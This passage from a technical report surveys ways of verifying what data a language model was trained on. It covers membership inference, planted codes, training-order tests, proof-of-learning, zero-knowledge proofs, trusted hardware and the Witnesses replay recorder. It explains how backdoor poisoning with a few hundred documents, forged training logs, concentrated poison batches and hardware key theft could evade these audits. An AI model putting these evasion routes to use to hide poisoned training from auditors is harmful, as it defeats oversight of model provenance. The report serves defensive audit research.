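These numbers depend on well-matched pairs, which an outsider may not have. An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object that drafts are usually less polished. Publishing a text also changes what appears elsewhere on the web. A model that was never trained on a page of the Harry Potter books will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than any other name the author might have picked, because so many other pages mention him.

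Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that no such test can prove what a commercial model was trained on. To measure a test's false positive rate, an outsider would have to retrain the model without the disputed data, and outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the money. This objection is strong in a lawsuit, where one side has to prove that a particular text was used. A defender against poisoning can tolerate more doubt, because a model that learned a malicious page's contents from copies on other sites is still poisoned.

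### Markers planted in advance

Data owners can avoid much of this difficulty by preparing their data before anyone collects it. Suppose the owner of the home-repair site picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and hides it in the site's pages. Later, the owner computes a model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the developer never used the site, the hidden code is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so it has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten lowest. The owner knows this error rate without retraining a model because they chose the code at random.

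The calculation holds only if the choice was truly random and nobody copied the code elsewhere. Watermarking spreads a similar signal through the text by slightly favouring certain words, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect it when 5% of the training text carries the watermark. They also accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as proof that the model was trained on it, but this standard is hard to meet. Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 items LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data were in it, and that reproducing even the easiest of those 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

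For security, a data supplier could put a different code in each delivery and later check which deliveries a model was trained on. These codes are, in effect, a harmless form of data poisoning. They would have to get through the developer's filters, which often remove random-looking text, and might need to appear many times to leave a measurable trace. The method doesn't help trace an attacker's documents, since an attacker has no reason to mark them.

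### Checking the declared order of training

Models fit recently seen data better than older data. An auditor can use this to check a developer's account of an entire training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask the developer for the data in order, the training code, and copies of the model saved along the way. For each item *d* and saved model *W*, they calculate

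M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*

A positive score means that the model predicts the item better than data it hasn't trained on. With three blocks of training data, the average scores of an honest run might look like this (again with invented figures):

| | Model after block 1 | Model after block 2 | Model after block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in block 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
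| Data in block 2 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Data in block 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Each block of data scores highest right after the model trains on it, and its score then falls. If the developer invented the middle model or skipped most of block 2, the 0.09 in the second row would shrink or disappear. In experiments on a small language model, Choi and colleagues detected both kinds of cheating with a 1% sample of the data. They estimate that their new tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

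They also require the developer to derive the order of the data from hashes of all the items, so that changing one item changes the whole order. This could catch the road-sign company if it trained on version 3 of its photographs and then showed the assessor version 3.1, which leaves out the doctored stop signs. Version 3.1 would produce a different order, which wouldn't match the saved models. But they tested only language models, and they warn that the method may need changes for image models that train on the same data many times.

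*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one copy of the model and the order of its training data. The test checks whether the model assigns higher probabilities to examples that came later in training. The correlation between an example's position and its probability is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough examples. Because developers shuffle their data at random, the researchers can calculate exactly how likely such a correlation would be by chance.

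This test has already exposed an error in a model's documentation. According to that documentation, the open model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of The Pile with duplicates removed. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's probabilities followed the order of the original version (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The test also works on fine-tuned models. It linked more than 40 of them to their base models, with a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. An assessor could therefore use the test to check a company's statement about whose model it started from, if the original developer runs the test or discloses at least part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

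### Why undeclared additions escape

All of these tests start from an item or a list that somebody already has. If the road-sign company declares version 3.1 from the start, derives the training order from it and also mixes in the doctored photographs without declaring them, every declared block can still show the expected pattern, and the extra photographs have no row in the table. Choi and colleagues state that their memorisation test can't detect such additions, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the same criticism of tests based on training order in general.

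Large additions can also show up in how far the parameters move between two saved models. That distance jumped when Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one block of ordinary web text. But the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would make up less than 0.1% of a block that size, even if the attacker could get them all into the same block. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors.

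A negative result for a single known document also tells a researcher almost nothing. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that a developer did or didn't train on the malicious page. The better of the two OLMo tests detects 8.8% of training documents at a false positive rate of 1%. If it doesn't flag the page, the probability that the page was in the training data falls only from 50% to 48%.

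A researcher who has found a set of poisoned documents could test them together, as in dataset inference. But if the documents reveal the trigger, giving it to the model and seeing how it responds is simpler.

Tests on the finished model can help show that a developer used the data it disclosed, but protecting against poisoning requires evidence that the developer used no other data.

### A limited role in standards

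A standard could still use these tests to catch false or careless records, such as the one for pythia-2.8b-deduped. It could require developers to record the training order, keep some intermediate models, and set aside a random sample from each source before training. These samples would give an assessor non-members that properly match the training data, which outsiders usually lack. The assessor could then check whether the developer used the collections it declared, including any safety data it claims to have added.

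The standard should also specify how to report the results. Banaei and colleagues recommend that anyone making claims about single documents report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and the precision for a stated share of members. An assessor could treat a flagged document as a reason to search the developer's records, but shouldn't treat it as proof. Developers should not be able to use a negative result as evidence that their training data contained no poison. To show that the model was trained on nothing else, a developer would need evidence from the training run itself.

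## Proving which data a training run used

Suppose the road-sign company publishes a commitment to its photographs before training. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, which fixes the dataset without revealing it. The company (the trainer) later delivers a model, and the council's assessor (the verifier) wants to know whether the declared training program produced that model using only the committed photographs.

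The commitment alone doesn't prove which data the training run used. The company could commit to version 3.1, which leaves out the doctored stop signs, but train on version 3. Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch (a small group of examples), so an undeclared photograph could enter at any update. Repeating the whole run to check would be far too expensive for a large model.

### Proof-of-learning

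*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers keep a log that others can check in part. One purpose was to settle who owns a model, since a thief would have the parameters but not the log. The log contains saved copies of the parameters, the examples used at each step, signatures of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier starts from one saved copy, trains for *k* steps on the recorded examples, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

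The verifier's recomputed result rarely matches the recorded one exactly, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a distance δ of the recorded one. To save work, it checks only the largest updates from each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forged log contains larger updates.

Attackers can exploit both shortcuts. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack in which a forger invents a series of closely spaced parameter copies that ends at the stolen model. The forger then alters some training examples until training on them barely moves the parameters. Each step then falls within δ, and the forgery takes less computation than honest training.

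Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only against lenient settings. One experiment with the attack let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps, and the attack failed when they reduced these numbers to 1% and 10 steps. But they built other attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings, and showed that a forger can control which updates the verifier checks. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves, and suggested that trainers commit to their datasets in advance.

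Developers now have three main alternatives: mathematical proof, special hardware, and replays that the trainer can't predict.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers. Take a model with one parameter, *w* = 3, and a training example with input *x* = 2 and correct answer *y* = 10. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 consists of four equations:

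- prediction: *p* = *w* × *x* = 6
- error: *e* = *p* − *y* = −4
- gradient: *g* = 2 × *e* × *x* = −16
- new parameter: *w*′ = *w* − 0.1 × *g* = 4.6

The trainer publishes commitments to the example, the old parameter and the new one. It then proves that it knows numbers that match the commitments and satisfy all four equations. If it had secretly used an example with *x* = 3, the new parameter would have been 3.6, and the equations would not hold for the committed example.

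A real update involves billions of such equations, but the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique that checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds of random questions, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. A trainer who lies will almost certainly fail at least one round.

The trainer does most of the computing work. AI processors are built for quick, approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while these proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers up to about 256 bits long. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. Proving one update of a small adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

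### What the published proofs establish

VeriLoRA, one of the systems Xia and colleagues review, proves a single training update. Each proof covers the model's predictions, the gradients and the change to the adapter, all on committed data. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At 249 seconds each, proving the 1,000 updates in a run of about four minutes would take nearly three days if done one after another.

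Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, go further by combining the proofs of individual updates into one for the whole run. Their proof shows that a declared program, using batches from a committed dataset, turned a public starting model into the released one. The commitment also covers each item's source, licence and processing, and the proof can enforce a data quota for each source. Proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, and anyone can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. However, the method covers only adapters, and it approximates some of the model's functions to make them easier to prove, which made the model's text predictions slightly worse. Xia and colleagues couldn't find the size of the tested model, so these times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

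Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, have a much cheaper method because they don't prove any training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset, including the dataset's root. The model's provider then proves four things:

- the signature is valid
- the committed differences between the original and fine-tuned parameters are correct
- certain numbers calculated from those differences are correct
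- the proof belongs to this particular question and answer

This took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop for a model fine-tuned on 800 biomedical examples. The timings are a little doubtful because the results for 8, 16 and 32 layers are identical to those for one, two and three datasets.

Namazi and colleagues argue that the proof ties the model to the signed dataset, but the four statements don't seem to support this. Suppose fine-tuning changes three parameters by (2, −1, 3). The method multiplies these changes by a list of pseudorandom numbers, say (4, 5, 1), and adds the results to get 6. If the provider had trained on a different dataset and the changes were (1, 0, 7), the sum would be 11. The provider could also prove that 11 is correct, since nothing in the proof connects the changes to the dataset. Their formal definition of a forgery covers only proofs that use a description the authority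 never signed, so it doesn't cover a provider that received a signed dataset and trained on something else.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every update of a large language model, so in *zkLLMPoT* they don't try to prove what a model learned from. Instead, the trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. This would let an auditor run the statistical tests described earlier without seeing the parameters, but it would not make their results more conclusive.

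### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. For the road-sign company, training in such an area could work like this:

1. The processor loads the training program and computes its hash.
2. The program reads the photographs and computes the root of their Merkle tree.
3. The program trains the model and computes its hash.
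4. The processor signs all three values with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.

In a procedure called attestation, the assessor checks the signature, compares the root with the published commitment, and confirms that the first hash belongs to a program that experts have reviewed. Akgül and colleagues warn that trusted hardware alone can't prove which data a trainer used. That is true if the processor attests only to the program, so the program must also hash the data.

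Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but users must trust the manufacturer and the design of the isolated area. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page describes an attack on such hardware. According to SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between a computer's main processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's isolated areas. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can also run AI programs outside the protected area of Nvidia's processors.

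The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a trainer who owns the data centre has. This requirement may still reassure a customer who rents a server and worries about other customers. It would help if the trainer rented the computers from an independent company, provided that company doesn't cooperate with the trainer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for stronger hardware. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would record hashes of the training data and erase its secrets if anyone opened the case. It would also account for all the computation, to show that the trainer did no undeclared work. To rule out poisoning, this accounting would have to be extremely precise, because a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor.

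### Recorded runs with random replay

Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, returns to the idea of a log but makes the checks unpredictable. A recording program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own computers. It starts the log with hashes of the initial model and the declared update procedure, then adds a record for each update:

1. It records short fingerprints of the parameters and the optimiser state (mainly running averages that shape the next update), along with hashes of the batch.
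2. The training program performs the update, and the recorder adds fingerprints of the result.
3. The recorder hashes the log so far together with a random number issued for this run. The result determines whether it replays the update. In the main tests, the chance was 1%.
4. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, applies the declared procedure to the recorded batch and compares the results.

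The trainer must commit to each result before learning whether the recorder will check it. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, and the recorder signs it with a single-use key, so nobody can rewrite an old record without detection. Each record must also begin with the fingerprints that ended the previous one.

The verifier checks the signatures, the links between records and the choice of replays, then confirms that the released model's fingerprint appears in the log, all without repeating any training.

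### Fingerprinting the parameters

Saving every version of a large model would take far too much space. Each copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Witnesses instead multiplies the parameters by fixed sets of random numbers, an operation called projection, and hashes the much shorter result.

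A simplified version with four parameters, (3, 1, 4, 2), shows how this works. The recorder calculates two sums, one with the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (1, 2, 3, 4):

- 3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10
- 3 + 2 + 12 + 8 = 25

If a cheat changes one parameter, the first sum changes. Raising one parameter and lowering another by the same amount preserves the first sum but changes the second. A change of (+1, −2, +1, 0) preserves both, because the new parameters (4, −1, 5, 2) also give 10 and 25. To go undetected with two sums, a cheat therefore has to change at least three of the four parameters. With 100 suitably chosen sums, the cheat would have to change at least 101 parameters.

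Witnesses combines this with a second check, in which the recorder compares one randomly chosen parameter exactly during each replay. The more parameters a hidden change affects, the more likely this comparison is to find it.

### Looking up a text

The recorder computes two kinds of hash for each batch. One is an ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole batch, and the other is a set of hashes that cover every run of *L* consecutive tokens. Suppose *L* is 3 and a batch contains the tokens 5, 2, 7 and 4. Treating each run as a three-digit number and taking the remainder after division by 97 gives:

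- 5, 2, 7 → 527, which leaves 42
- 2, 7, 4 → 274, which leaves 80

The real system uses much larger numbers to avoid accidental matches. Someone with a copy of the malicious home-repair page can compute its hashes and search the log for them. A match for a long passage shows that the passage was in a recorded batch, and the lack of a match shows that it wasn't.

The audit schemes described earlier had no easy way to prove that an item was absent, and this could provide one. Outsiders can also look up an item in the log without asking the developer, although the log, like similar methods, misses reworded copies.

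Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. At that size, with 1% of updates replayed, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. On the same hardware, training with and without the recorder gave identical results.

### How often cheating escapes

Suppose the trainer uses undeclared data in *k* updates, and a replay always exposes a bad update. If the recorder replays each update with probability *c*, the chance that it misses all of them is

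(1 − *c*)ᵏ

| Bad updates | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% | 13% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 250 | 8% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

If the recorder replays 1% of updates, a trainer who adds one poisoned document to each of 250 updates would probably get caught. But those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and large training runs can process millions of tokens in a single update. A trainer who put all the documents into three updates would escape 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those three updates, the recorder would need to replay about 63% of the run.

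Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning at the 1% rate, but they spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. The gibberish experiment placed its documents at random, so it doesn't show whether poison works as well when it is concentrated in a few updates.

The simple formula fits ordinary cheating, because training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state, which a replay compares in full. It doesn't fit a trainer who edits the parameters directly, leaves the optimiser state as declared and hides the edit from the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma's fuller bound allows for this. It puts the chance of escape, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, at no more than

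max(1 − *c* × *g* / *N*, 1 − *c*)ᵏ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *g* is the smallest number that a hidden edit can affect. Suppose *g* is 1,000 and *N* is 2 billion. The exact comparison of one random parameter then has only a 1 in 2 million chance of landing on an edited one. With 1% of updates replayed, the bound for 250 bad updates is above 99.999%, so the proof gives almost no protection against this kind of edit.

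Their experiments are more reassuring. The researchers tried to make a 100-million-parameter model behave differently on chosen text without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt whose results they plotted. This is good evidence that such edits are hard to hide, but it comes from one small model and only the attacks the researchers thought of.

### What Witnesses assumes

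The most important assumption is that the trainer can't forge the recorder's signatures. The recorder keeps its signing secrets in an obfuscated program, which is deliberately made hard to understand or alter. A trainer who extracted the secrets could fabricate the entire log. A stolen attestation key poses the same danger, but here only software protects the secrets, and the attacker doesn't need to attach a device to the memory.

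Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a valid log for a model with undeclared training data, and the agent failed. They did not commission a full security audit. They also describe a safer version that would use cryptographic proofs for the recorder's own work, but the overhead they report is for the obfuscated program, not the safer version.

The trainer must also be unable to keep restarting training until the random checks happen to miss every bad update. The verifier therefore issues a new random number for each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. This rule is essential because restarting can take far fewer attempts than Liu and Sharma suggest. Their average of about 100 full training runs holds only for about 458 bad updates. With 250, it would take about 12 runs, and with three, the first attempt would usually succeed.

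Another assumption limits the size of the update procedure, because a trainer could hide training data inside it. The limit would have to be tight, since 250 poisoned documents take up less than two megabytes. The verifier also needs to see the initial model. Inspecting it is enough if its parameters are random numbers, but if the company starts from someone else's pretrained model, the parameters may already contain a backdoor that inspection is unlikely to reveal.

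### Poison in the declared data

None of these methods shows whether the declared data is harmless. If a developer commits to a copy of Wikipedia that contains a well-timed malicious edit and trains on exactly that copy, the zero-knowledge proof will be valid, the trusted processor will sign the correct root, and every replay will match.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, Akgül and colleagues' commitment prevents later changes to the source and licence recorded for each item, but the supplier may have given false ones.

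A trainer could also prove that each batch met certain rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a declared content filter ran throughout training, which would help against poisoned data that the filter can detect. A quota on each source would limit how much data a single malicious supplier could contribute, but it would not limit poisoned data spread thinly over many websites.

The proof still protects against a dishonest developer or an employee who adds poisoned data without declaring it. If someone later finds poison in the declared data, investigators can rely on the declaration when looking for affected models.

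### The distance to the largest models

The published tests are much smaller than the training runs of leading developers:

| Method | Largest published test | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One adapter update on a 13-billion-parameter model | About 1,000 times the update's running time | Too slow for a full pretraining run |
| Witnesses | Pretraining with 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Depends on an obfuscated program |

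Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest model in the Witnesses tests. Its developers trained it on 16,384 processors, while Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of Witnesses on two. This overhead rose fairly predictably with model size, but coordinating thousands of processors could cause problems that don't appear with two. Trusted hardware is easier to scale because it runs the training program itself, without a separate proof of each calculation.

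Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training a leading model by about 500,000. Their proposed design combines several of the methods above. The trainer commits to the data and the program, publishes hashes of intermediate results during training, and proves only the parts an auditor selects at random. Devices controlled by the auditor would record the traffic between computers, so the trainer couldn't fabricate a run.

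Their design also addresses the rounding problem that weakened proof-of-learning. It makes the processors produce exactly the same results each time, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimate a total overhead of 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run.

Nobody has built the full system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years, compared with six to ten years for special verification hardware. They list 13 unsolved problems, including how to cover both the reinforcement learning that many developers use after pretraining and models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.
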